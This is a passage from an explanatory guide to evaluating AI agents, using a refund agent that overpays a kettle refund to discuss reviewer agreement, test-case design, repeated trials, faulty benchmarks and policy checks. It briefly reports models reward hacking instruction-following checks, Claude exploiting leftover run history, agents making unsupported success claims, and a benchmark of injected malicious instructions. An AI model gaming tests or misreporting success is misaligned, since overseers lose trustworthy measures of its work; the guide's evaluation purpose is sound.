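| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Type of failure | Not reported | 0.65 |
| Im | Whether the agent handled the request correctly | 84.2% | 0.69 |
| Im | Whether the agent was right to change data or leave it alone | 75.0% | 0.48 |
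| Im | Whether the agent complied with policy | 65.0% | 0.32 |
| Im | The same, after a meeting about the criterion | 74.2% | 0.31 |

The studies used different material, so comparisons between them are rough. But Im's reviewers judged the same sessions each time, and their agreement still depended heavily on the question. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found a similar spread among raters of students' answers to economics tasks. On Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, the raters reached 0.68 for a formal yes-or-no check and 0.30 for coherence on a scale from 0 to 3. They reached only 0.17 for a yes-or-no question about argumentation, so turning a vague quality into a yes-or-no question evidently doesn't make people agree on it.

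Im's meeting about policy compliance had a mixed result. The reviewers decided that an agent complies if the final state complies, even if the agent made a mistake earlier and corrected it. Raw agreement rose, but both reviewers now passed more sessions, so chance agreement rose too and kappa barely changed. AC₁ rose from 0.32 to 0.60. The new rule also made the criterion more lenient. An agent that sent a refund and only then verified the customer's identity might now count as compliant, which a company worried about fraud would not want. The two reviewers were Im and a colleague, so two strangers might have agreed less.

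The physicians' judgments suggest that better wording has limits. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas could attribute only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement to which criterion was being applied. Missing information had a clearer effect, but it explained only about 3%. Most of the variation came from the individual case, and nothing the researchers measured predicted it well. However, all 34 criteria were "consensus criteria" from an established benchmark, so the study can't show how much harm careless wording would do.

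Some disagreement between reviewers may be worth keeping. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) contrasts two questions about a medical note. Disagreement about whether the note preserved an emergency instruction signals an error, but clinicians can have good reasons to differ about whether the note is complete enough. The paper cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist provided the reference. In the refund case, reviewers who disagree about the amount should look at the order again. If they disagree about whether the explanation was clear, the company might do better to record both verdicts.

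### Revising criteria while grading

People often find out what they mean by a criterion only when they apply it. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

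Participants who shared a criterion could still disagree about how to apply it. All of them had a criterion against hashtags, but when a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted the model to leave Nike out and another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." The study had only nine participants, in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common drift is, but it explains why a criterion written before anyone has read real traces is likely to need changes.

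Such changes can make a criterion more sensible, but they can also lead reviewers to accept the agent's recurring mistakes. A reviewer who sees dozens of small overpayments may start to regard them as normal. The person responsible for the refund policy should decide whether these overpayments are acceptable, preferably before the main round of grading.

A pilot round helps to settle these decisions early. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 samples to find ambiguities and missing rules before five annotators began the formal work. In *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models clarify scientific computing tasks, an annotator first scored five cases whose expected scores the researchers had already agreed on. Where the scores differed, the researchers tightened the wording and kept the expected scores. That makes sense if they were sure of the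 right verdict and unsure only of the wording.

A pilot will not reveal every gap in the criteria. Im's reviewers had frozen their guidelines and labelled all 120 sessions before they decided how to label sessions in which the customer confirms a change but leaves before the agent makes it. The new rule affected seven sessions. Im kept the original labels and recorded a reason for each change, so other people can check the effect. Microsoft advises treating a changed rubric as a new measuring instrument whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Measuring agreement on new traces after a revision is also safer, because reviewers may remember their discussion of the old ones.

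Asking a model to improve criteria can make them worse. When Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus review a good handwritten set for gaps and ambiguity without any labels, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, because the model added its own ideas of what a report should contain. Revision based on labels worked better. A model-written set at first passed only 5.6% of correct reports, often because it required advice that the task hadn't asked for, but it passed more than 80% after one revision based on human-style pass or fail labels for 36 reports. These were synthetic tasks with only Claude models, but *ResearchRubrics* (2025) also found that automatic rewriting of criteria reduced agreement between people and LLM judges by 15% to 20%, whereas short concrete examples improved it by 3% to 4%.

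### Do small criteria miss the whole?

Critics of detailed rubrics argue that experts recognise good work as a whole and cannot list everything that makes it good. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write each document at three levels of quality. The lawyers scored the documents for some tasks with detailed rubrics written by legal experts, and for other tasks they chose the better of two documents.

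The simple choice identified the document with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for the rubric scores, where 50% is chance. It was also faster, with a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment instead of 4.7. About three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics often showed no difference between the documents.

The result is harder to interpret because the better documents were usually longer. In a follow-up with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' preference beyond chance was associated with length. The lawyers may have been biased towards long documents, or they may have preferred thorough legal work, which takes more words. The rubrics may also have covered different qualities from those the researchers varied.

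Splitting up a judgment doesn't guarantee better agreement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that simpler prompts did not reliably bring LLM judges closer to human graders, although representative examples and added context helped.

The main objection to comparing whole documents is that a preference gives no reason another person can check. Yang and colleagues themselves point out that rubrics let reviewers audit each criterion. A preference also doesn't show whether either document is acceptable, and on live traffic there is usually only one session to judge. For legal drafting, where quality is hard to list in advance, the lawyers' results are a good argument for comparing whole documents. Refunds are different because much of the work has a right answer. A reviewer comparing the kettle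 session with a curt one that refunded the correct $68 might well prefer the polite agent that sent $86.

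## Building test cases that define correct behaviour

To judge the kettle refund, a reviewer has to work out from the order how much the customer paid for the kettle. A test case stores that answer, $68, and the customer's request before the agent runs. If the stored answer is wrong, the evaluator will fail every refund of the correct amount, and two reviewers who trust the stored answer will agree with that wrong verdict.

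### Four kinds of reference

An expected answer is the reply that the agent should give, or a fact that the reply should contain. AWS's *Dataset schema*, which describes the format of test cases in AgentCore, gives the example question "What is 15 + 27?" with the answer 42. An expected answer works well when only the reply matters. It can't confirm that the agent issued a refund, because a reply announcing a $68 refund would match even if the agent never called the refund tool. The evaluator also needs a rule for deciding when a differently worded reply means the same as the expected answer.

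Assertions are plain-language statements about the session, such as "Agent used the weather tool when asked about weather". They can cover almost anything and don't depend on the agent's exact words, but they miss whatever their author didn't think of. A person or an LLM judge also has to interpret them, so they should be worded as carefully as any other criterion.

An expected tool sequence lists the tools in the order the agent should call them. AWS stores only the tools' names, so a check against this list can't distinguish a $68 refund from an $86 one. A sequence can also be too strict. Anthropic found that checking exact steps makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes the designers didn't foresee. It generally prefers to grade the result. The refund policy is a partial exception, since the identity check has to come before the refund.

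An expected end state describes what the company's records should contain after the session, for example one refund of $68 in the ledger. It is the hardest of the four for an agent to fake. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes evaluators automatically. In that system, when the end state and the trace both bear on a requirement, the end state determines the result.

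The end state does not show how the agent got there or what it told the customer. It is also a poor guide when the correct outcome is no change. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which assesses public tests against a checklist, marks τ-bench down because some of its tasks have an empty reference, so an agent that does nothing could pass them.

### The refund case in full

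A dataset in AWS's format contains scenarios, each of which is one conversation. In a predefined scenario, the software sends the customer's messages exactly as the author wrote them. The kettle case could look like this, with two parts that AWS's format lacks, the starting state and the end-state check:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Order 5512 contains a kettle at $68 and a set of mugs at $18. The ledger has no refund for it. |
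| scenario_id | refund-damaged-kettle |
| input | "The kettle in order 5512 arrived damaged. I'd like my money back for it. The mugs are fine and I'm keeping them." |
| expected_response | "I have refunded $68 for the damaged kettle." |
| expected_trajectory | verify_identity, get_order, process_refund, send_confirmation |
| assertions | The agent confirmed the customer's identity before its first call to process_refund. The refund equals what the customer paid, after discounts, for the damaged items that they wanted to return. The agent's closing message gives the same amount as the refund. |
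| metadata | Date of the original session, version of the refund policy |
| End-state check | The ledger has exactly one refund for order 5512, and it is for $68. No other order has changed. |

AWS passes the expected response to Correctness, the assertions to Goal Success Rate, and the trajectory to the three evaluators that compare tool sequences. To check the end state, the company would restore a test copy of its database before each run and have its own program read the ledger afterwards. All the AWS reference fields are optional, and if a scenario has none, the evaluators that can work without a reference do so. An author who forgets a field may therefore get a score instead of an error.

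In this case, the original kettle session would fail the end-state check because the ledger has $86, but it would pass a sequence check that allows extra calls. An agent that refunds $68 and writes only "Your refund is on its way" would pass the end-state check but might fail a comparison with the expected response. The company needs to decide in advance which checks a session must pass. For refunds, the end state and the identity assertion seem essential, and a missing amount in the reply is a smaller fault that the company could count separately.

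### When a language model plays the customer

A fixed script works badly if the agent asks a question that the script's writer did not expect. If the agent offers a new kettle instead of a refund, for example, the conversation stops because the predefined scenario above has no second message. AWS also supports simulated scenarios, in which a language model plays the customer. The test writer supplies the first message and a profile with background, a goal and optional traits. AWS's *Build a test suite that grows with your agent* explains that after each reply the model assesses whether it has reached the goal, writes its next message and signals whether to stop. The default limit is ten turns.

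A scenario with a simulated customer can't have a fixed answer for each turn, because AWS matches expected responses to the agent's replies by position. In one run the customer may ask for the refund at once, and in another they may first ask how long refunds take. In the second run the agent's first reply would be about timing, so comparing it with "I have refunded $68" would fail a good agent. A fixed tool sequence has the same weakness, because an extra question may call for an extra lookup. For simulated scenarios AWS therefore accepts only assertions, which should describe the outcome however the agent reaches it.

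The company's end-state check would still work if the profile specifies what the customer wants. If the simulated customer accepts a replacement kettle, the $68 in the test case is no longer correct, so the profile should have the customer insist on a refund and keep the mugs. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar problem in τ-bench, where ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer could take the conversation off its intended course in eight of the 50 airline tasks.

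AWS recommends simulated customers for discovering failures that nobody has seen yet, and predefined scenarios for making sure that known failures don't return.

### From a real failure to a frozen case

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. If the agent is already in use, the bug tracker and support queue are good places to find them. AWS gives the example of an agent that briefs stockbrokers and repeatedly quoted prices that had drifted more than 2% from the live value, read a broker's profile before identifying the broker, and leaked one broker's personal details into another's session. Complaints are a biased source, however. A customer who receives $18 too much has little reason to complain, so the company would probably find the kettle error only by reading a sample of ordinary sessions.

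The author then writes a reference solution, a complete session that passes every check. This shows that an agent can pass the case and that the checks accept correct work. If a strong model fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic first suspects a problem with the task rather than the model.

A reference solution can't show that the checks reject bad work. Zhang and colleagues tested for both before they trusted any benchmark's verdicts. Depending on the benchmark, they used up to five conditions:

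- The evaluator accepts the reference solution.
- It accepts some prepared attempts and rejects others.
- If someone deletes a check, at least one prepared attempt reveals the loss.
- A person settles every verdict that contradicts the intended one.
- Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

On τ²-bench their attempts included an agent's run, the same run without its last change to the database, and a run in which the agent did nothing. The company could prepare a similar set for the kettle case:

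| Prepared session | Correct verdict | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check, then a $68 refund | Pass | None |
| No action and no reply | Fail | End state |
| Reply announces a $68 refund, but the agent never sent one | Fail | End state |
| Refund of $86 | Fail | End state, amount assertion |
| Refund of $68, sent twice | Fail | End state |
| Refund of $68 before the identity check | Fail | Identity assertion |

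Only the identity assertion flags the last session. Without it, an agent that sent money to unverified customers could pass the end-state check every time.

The collection also needs cases in which the agent should not send a refund. Anthropic learned this when testing web search in its Claude app. Testing only questions that need a search tends to produce an agent that searches for almost everything, so Anthropic added questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. A refund agent needs cases such as a customer who has missed the deadline for returns, one who only wants to know how refunds work, and one whose $140 request must go to a person. The ledger should not change in any of these cases, so an agent that crashed would pass the end-state check. Each case therefore needs an assertion about what the agent should do instead, such as explaining the deadline.

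Two experts should then work out the correct result independently. If they disagree, for instance over the delivery charge, the person responsible for the policy should decide and record the reason, since a vote would leave the policy unclear. Until then the case should stay out of the collection, because it would be unfair to fail an agent on a rule the company hasn't settled.

Finally, the company freezes the collection. AWS keeps an editable draft of each dataset and lets users publish it as a numbered version that nobody can change. A test run on version 3 always uses the same cases, whatever people have since added to the draft. If the cases could change between runs, a higher score might mean only that they had become easier. If someone later corrects a reference, the company should publish a new version and run both the old and new agents on it, so that it can compare them fairly.

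Even after the file is frozen, the things it depends on can change. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found that 12 of its 89 command-line tasks had broken after release because a software package, website or other outside resource had changed. They recommend rerunning the reference solution to catch such breakage. In the refund case, a test that read prices from the live shop would go wrong as soon as the kettle was discounted.

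Each run should also start from a clean copy of the records. If a refund from an earlier run is still in the ledger, the next correct run will add a second refund and fail. Leftover data can also help an agent. Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history of code changes from previous runs.

### Repeated trials

An agent may handle a case correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Anthropic calls each attempt a trial and describes two ways to summarise several of them. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If every trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

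pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, the two measures quickly move apart:

| Trials (k) | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 42.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 23.7% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.6% |

A high pass@k is useful when someone can throw away the failed attempts, as a programmer can with code that doesn't run. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer and sends real money, so pass^k is more relevant. If the agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, there is only a 42% chance that three customers with the same request will all receive the right amount.

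These formulas apply to a single case. An average of 75% over a collection of cases can come from very different patterns of results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a model from 2025, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always passed three-quarters of the refund cases and always failed the others, its pass^10 would be 75%, not 5.6%. The company could also fix the problem much more easily, because it could see exactly which cases fail.

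It is therefore better to estimate pass^k for each case and then average the estimates. For a case with c successes in n trials, Kirgis and colleagues divide the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With six successes in eight trials and k = 3, this gives 20 ÷ 56, or 35.7%. Cubing the 75% success rate gives 42.2%, but that method overestimates pass^k on average because the rate is only an estimate from eight trials. METR runs each of its tasks six times.

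Limits on time and other resources also affect the result. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, more than half of the failed trials had run out of time. With the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in one scaffold than in another, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. Similarly, a ten-turn limit in a simulated refund conversation could cause a slow agent to fail when it would have sent the right amount on the eleventh turn.

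### When the test case is wrong

Several well-known tests have contained faulty cases. The Claude Opus 4.5 scores below date from late 2025 and no longer show what the best models can do, but they show how much a faulty case can distort a result.

Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% for two reasons. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), a post from the team behind the test, reports that replacing the team's scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score to 78%. This gain doesn't show whether the test's reference answers were correct. The other 17 points came from corrections to the test. The team accepted the model's answers on eight tasks and removed a ninth that depended on a dataset no longer online.

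The developers had set the faulty references carefully, running each task three times and accepting answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which another run's result should usually fall. If the three results were identical, the interval had no width, and the evaluator rejected answers that differed only in later decimal places. The best agents scored about 20% when the developers built the test, so there were few correct answers to expose the problem.

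Some Terminal-Bench tasks asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. Anthropic points out that an agent could follow the instructions and still fail such a task. People and language models had reviewed version 2.0 before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues still had to repair 28 of its 89 tasks. In 16 of the 28, the instructions and the tests didn't match. One task's tests required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, which the instructions never mentioned.

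After the repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. Agents' scores changed by up to 12 points, and some agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order stayed much the same. Some repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest agents scored lower on the new version.

The METR tasks that required agents to exceed their stated target score had a worse effect, because they failed models that stopped at the target and favoured those that ignored it and kept going. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a wider clean-up in January 2026, which removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

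The right verdict is less obvious in an airline task from τ²-bench. Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the reference allowed. The evaluator failed it, although Anthropic regards its solution as better for the user. The airline might disagree. If a refund agent found a similar loophole, the company would have to either accept it and update the test case, or close it and update the policy.

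Removing faulty cases can also make an agent seem to have improved more than it has. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. To find possibly faulty tasks, they looked for those that agents passed less than 5% of the time and those on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Two LLM judges then read the traces without seeing the official result, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

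Most of that increase follows from arithmetic. The two averages imply that pass^5 on the removed tasks was about 1.6%, and removing half of a test's tasks nearly doubles the average when that half scores close to zero. The errors were real, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth. But a search that starts from low pass rates is unlikely to find faulty cases that accept incorrect work, and correcting those would lower the score.

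### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, July 2026) compared the official verdicts of four tool-use benchmarks with human verdicts. τ²-bench and BFCL v4 (the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) are graded mainly by code. MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench use LLM judges, and their tools connect to the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Three experts read the full trace of each run, including tool results and changes to the environment, and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They settled disagreements by discussion or a further ruling.

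The official verdict was wrong in 92 of 496 runs, or 18.5%. A false fail is a run that the evaluator failed and the experts passed, and a false pass is the reverse. The audit separates the two only for τ²-bench:

| Benchmark | Runs | Wrong verdicts | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 112 | 11 (9.8%) | 8 (7.1%) | 3 (2.7%) |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 (20.0%) | Not reported | Not reported |
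| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 (13.5%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 (30.5%) | Not reported | Not reported |

On τ²-bench, the false fails came from strict comparisons of the database or the reply. In one task, the customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of their other flights. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and answered $708. The reference answer was $1,628, which included flights that the customer was cancelling, so the evaluator failed a run in which every tool call and the final database were correct. In one of the false passes, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a person without starting a return. The expected database was identical to the original, so the evaluator passed a run that had changed nothing.

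BFCL v4 compares the agent's calls and the resulting state with stored ones. In the 50 multi-turn tasks that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined more closely, 20 of the 25 official failures were labelled "state mismatch". In some of these, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the resulting state differed from the stored one only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The company's end-state check could also fail an agent that handled the request correctly if it compared the whole customer record, including the time of the last login, instead of just the refund and any changes to other orders.

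LiveMCPBench has no fixed reference in normal use. Each time someone runs the test, a language model writes a new list of the key points that a good answer to each task needs, and a judge uses that list to grade the run. The human-written steps for each task serve only as a backup. The audit gives less detail on MCP-Atlas, but it lists scoring based on the answer alone and unsupported claims of success among the problems of LLM-judged tests.

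Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same settings, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The standard deviation of 5.4 points is more informative than the range, which tends to widen with more runs. With this much variation, a five-point difference between two agents, each tested once, is weak evidence that one is better. The agent redid the tasks in every run, so the audit's results don't show how much of the variation came from the agent and how much from the judge.

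The audit has some weaknesses. It used one agent for τ²-bench and another for the other three tests, and a different agent might expose different faults. The experts spent about 10.8 minutes per run, or 89 hours in total, and the audit doesn't report how often they agreed before adjudication. It lists the flight example under τ²-bench's retail tasks, which suggests a labelling error.

The audit's rates are also hard to extend to whole benchmarks. The audit describes its human review as covering flagged runs, but doesn't explain what caused a run to be flagged. This may not matter for LiveMCPBench, because 95 is the number of tasks in a full run, but it could matter a great deal for a larger test. Suppose a test has 1,000 verdicts, a program flags 200 as suspicious, and reviewers find that 40 of those are wrong. The error rate among flagged verdicts is 20%. If 1% of the other 800 are also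 wrong, the error rate for the whole test is 4.8%, and reviewing only the flagged verdicts would miss eight errors.

Buchanan and colleagues measured this effect on a smaller scale. They applied their audit method to 34 randomly chosen tasks from a new collection, Harbor-Index, whose developers then reviewed all 34 by hand. The method flagged 14 tasks, of which 12 (86%) were faulty. The manual review found three defects that the method had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. At least 15 of the 34 tasks (44%) were therefore faulty. A company that checks only suspicious refund cases should also check a random sample of the others, including cases that the agent passed.

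## Checking formats and policies

Some checks don't need a stored answer. A program can read a trace and tell whether the arguments of a refund call are well formed, or whether the identity check came before the refund. The kettle session can pass every check of this kind, because a wrong refund amount can still be well formed and within policy.

### Format checks

A format check tests the form of a message or tool call, whether or not its content is true. Agents often exchange data in JSON, a text format that consists of named fields and their values. A schema lists the fields that a piece of JSON must contain and the type of each value. Here are five common checks, with invented rules for the refund agent:

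| Check | Rule | Wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validity | The arguments of process_refund include an order number and a numerical amount | An amount of 86 instead of 68 |
| Required fields | Every refund has a reason | A reason that consists of one space |
| Allowed values | The currency is USD, EUR or GBP | GBP for an order in dollars |
| Length | The closing message has at most 80 words | "Done." |
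| Forbidden strings | No message contains 16 digits in a row | A card number with a space after every fourth digit |

Small details of a check's code can change its result. AWS's *Custom code-based evaluator* contains a sample check that passes a turn if the agent's response is valid JSON. Python, the sample's language, accepts a bare 42 as valid JSON, so a reply with no fields would pass. The sample also returns "Fail" if it finds no response in the trace, which makes a gap in the log look like a malformed reply. AWS's return format has a separate error result, which would suit this case better.

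### Correct form, wrong content

In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often well-formed output is also correct. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a checked answer. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were right. The best score for values was 83.0% on Wikipedia passages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one case the source supported "country music artist" and the model returned "American country music artist", which any schema validator would accept.

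The scoring was strict, so a model that wrote "United States" where the answer was "American" got no credit. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning where they could. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a current model would mislead someone, but they show that a schema check reveals little about whether the values are correct.

Researchers also use format rules to test how well models follow instructions. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), the first well-known test, IFEval (2023), had 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a program could check, such as "write in fewer than 400 words". Leading models failed 20% to 40% of the formatting instructions. A harder successor, IFBench (2025), has 58 types. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind it, gives examples such as sentences of equal length and a keyword in an exact position. In November 2026,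 Grok 4.3 ranked first with 83.3% on the *IFBench Benchmark* page of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

The IFBench ranking differs from rankings of general ability. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall index, but the leading Claude models scored only 54% to 59% on IFBench. One explanation Ai2 reports is that developers train models less for instruction following than for coding and tool use.

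Some models may also score well by neglecting the question. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges rate IFBench answers from 1 to 10. Models that met more constraints tended to get lower ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the program's check but was rated 2.00.

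Training on such checks can make the problem worse. Across five small model configurations, Yoon and colleagues found that using only the program's result as the reward raised the constraint score from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the average quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Odd constraints may make good answers harder to write, and the judges' prompt favoured depth, so the ratings don't purely measure neglect of answer quality. A company that tunes its agent to pass format checks should measure answer quality separately.

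Checks on the final text also can't cover instructions about how to do the work, such as reading every file. The evaluator needs the trace to check those.

### "Verify identity before refunding" as a program

Most policies for agents concern actions. *PROBE* (2026), a system for auditing agents, defines policy compliance by which tools an agent may call, what arguments it may use, what confirmations it needs first, what state the database must be in and what the agent must disclose.

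The refund company's rule is that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it sends a refund. In a form that a program can test, a session passes if every refund call r has an identity check v that meets three conditions:

- v confirmed the customer's identity.
- v returned its result before r started.
- v and r concern the same customer.

A simpler program might look only for the name verify_identity before the name process_refund. The two programs would disagree about several sessions:

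| Session | Names only | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity confirmed, then a refund to the same customer | Pass | Pass |
| Refund, then identity confirmed | Fail | Fail |
| No refund | Pass | Does not apply |
| Identity check fails, then a refund | Pass | Fail |
| Agent verifies one customer and refunds another | Pass | Fail |
| The trace has lost the result of the identity check | Pass | Cannot tell |

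A session with no refund passes the simpler check because a statement about every refund is trivially true when there are none. Counting these sessions can hide a serious problem. If 900 of 1,000 sessions have no refund and the agent breaks the rule in 20 of the other 100, the compliance rate is 98% across all sessions but 80% among sessions with a refund.

The program must read the result of the identity check because a tool can run without a technical error and still return "not confirmed". It must also match the customer in the identity check to the customer in the refund. If the refund call includes an order number but not the customer, the program has to find the customer through the order. In long sessions, AWS may shorten the record it sends to an evaluator if the record exceeds 6 MB. If the missing part contained the identity check, a program that ignored the gap would report a violation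 that never happened.

In the kettle session, the agent confirmed the customer's identity at step 1 and sent the refund to the same customer at step 4. The $86 refund is below the $100 limit, and the arguments are well formed. The session therefore passes the format check and both policy checks, even though the amount is wrong.

### Four checks for a market-data agent

AWS's *Build custom code-based evaluators in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* applies the same approach to a sample agent for stockbrokers. It has four programs:

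| Check | Reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output | One turn | Each tool's response fits its expected pattern, such as a stock symbol and a price |
| Prices | One turn | Each price in the reply is within 2% of an outside source |
| Workflow | Session | The agent identified the broker, then used the broker's profile, then called the market data and news tools |
| Personal data | Session | The replies contain no high-risk data, such as card numbers, and few contact details |

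The price check's verdict depends on its tolerance and on when it runs. According to the article, an error of 0.1% can change a trading decision, yet the default tolerance is 2%. If a share costs $200, a quote of $203 passes. Users can narrow the tolerance, but the program fetches the outside price when it runs, and on live traffic AWS evaluates a session only after it has ended. The market may have moved by then, and someone who repeats the check an hour later could get the opposite verdict. Storing the outside price and its time in the trace would let a reviewer reproduce the result.

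AWS classes the check for personal data as code, but the check relies on Amazon Comprehend, a machine-learning service for analysing text, so it can misjudge a reply. It fails a session if it finds a social security number, but only lowers the score if it finds too many names, telephone numbers or addresses. A session could therefore pass even if the agent gave one broker a telephone number belonging to another broker. Whether a number is a leak depends on whose it is, so to catch such leaks the program would also have to compare the number with the profile of the broker in the conversation.

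### Policies that need interpretation

Suppose the company's policy also allows refunds after the deadline "in exceptional circumstances". A program can calculate that a customer returned the kettle 12 days late, but deciding whether a hospital stay counts as an exceptional circumstance takes judgment.

Microsoft's Task Adherence is an LLM judge for such policies. It reads the agent's instructions and earlier steps, decides whether the agent's actions followed the rules, procedures and policy constraints, and returns a pass or fail with a reason. The instructions are optional input, and without them the judge has no policy to apply. The reason in Microsoft's sample output is "Agent followed system instructions correctly", which is too general for a reviewer to check. A custom judge could instead name the rule and the step in the trace that its verdict depends on.

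The judge also needs instructions on how strictly to apply the policy. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes an LLM judge that reads the policy, the conversation and a tool-specific checklist before each tool call. In one version, a single unmet item blocks the call. In another, the judge may allow the call if the full policy doesn't require that item in the circumstances. The stricter version is easier to review, but it blocks permitted calls if the checklist omits an exception. Access to the full policy can also cause errors. In Im's study, it led GPT-5.6 Sol to mark many more correct sessions as failures.

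Combining code and judgment may work better. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model writes a Python function for each tool that changes data. The function calculates the facts the policy depends on and reports any violation that is certain from the records. An LLM reviewer then uses this information to judge the call. On held-out airline tasks, the first version of the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct calls. After the model repaired the code using up to 16 flagged calls from other tasks, along with the relevant records, that rate fell to 1.4%. For the late kettle, the function would supply "12 days late", and the reviewer would only have to judge the hospital stay.

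### Translating written policies into code

Writing every rule by hand is slow, so several research groups have language models do it. *interwhen* (2026) generates a program for each rule and a list of the actions that should trigger it. In one example, the program checks where the refund for a cancelled order goes. *interwhen* can also generate a formal specification and a machine-checked proof that the program matches it. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches what the company meant.

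*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates policies into Datalog, a logic programming language, and recommends checking that each written requirement has at least one formal rule representing it and that each formal rule has a basis in the written policy. These checks are needed because a program that enforces the rules can't recover a condition that the translation left out.

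In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a 26-billion-parameter model to translate the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench into rules for tool calls. By comparing the candidate rules with the list of tools, a program could find defects in 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules. One candidate blocked every tool, including the two that perform the verification, until the agent had verified the customer, so no conversation could have continued. Another would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight.

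Comparing rules with the tool list can't reveal a rule that runs but misstates the policy. A telecom policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by applying the rule to old traces, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The refund company could test its own rules on old sessions before relying on them.

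Even a correct translation of a policy depends on how the policy is interpreted. Without any enforcement, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed airline data broke at least one rule. On the same traces, a more permissive reading of the clause about customer confirmation lowered the rate to 36.8%. The company therefore has to choose a reading before it can interpret the rate.

### Compliance alongside success

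An agent may break a policy rule in a session that succeeds, or follow every rule and achieve nothing. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 17 of 98 successful τ²-bench airline runs by one model without policy enforcement broke a rule. In a different set of runs, also without enforcement, 10 of 189 successful runs did. These rates are fairly low partly because a forbidden change often leaves the database in the wrong state, which makes the run fail the success test too.

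The same study found violations in 71 of 570 successful runs on AgentDojo, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In 26 of the 71, the user had asked for the forbidden action. A reviewer would have to decide whether the agent was wrong in those 26 runs or the rule was too strict.

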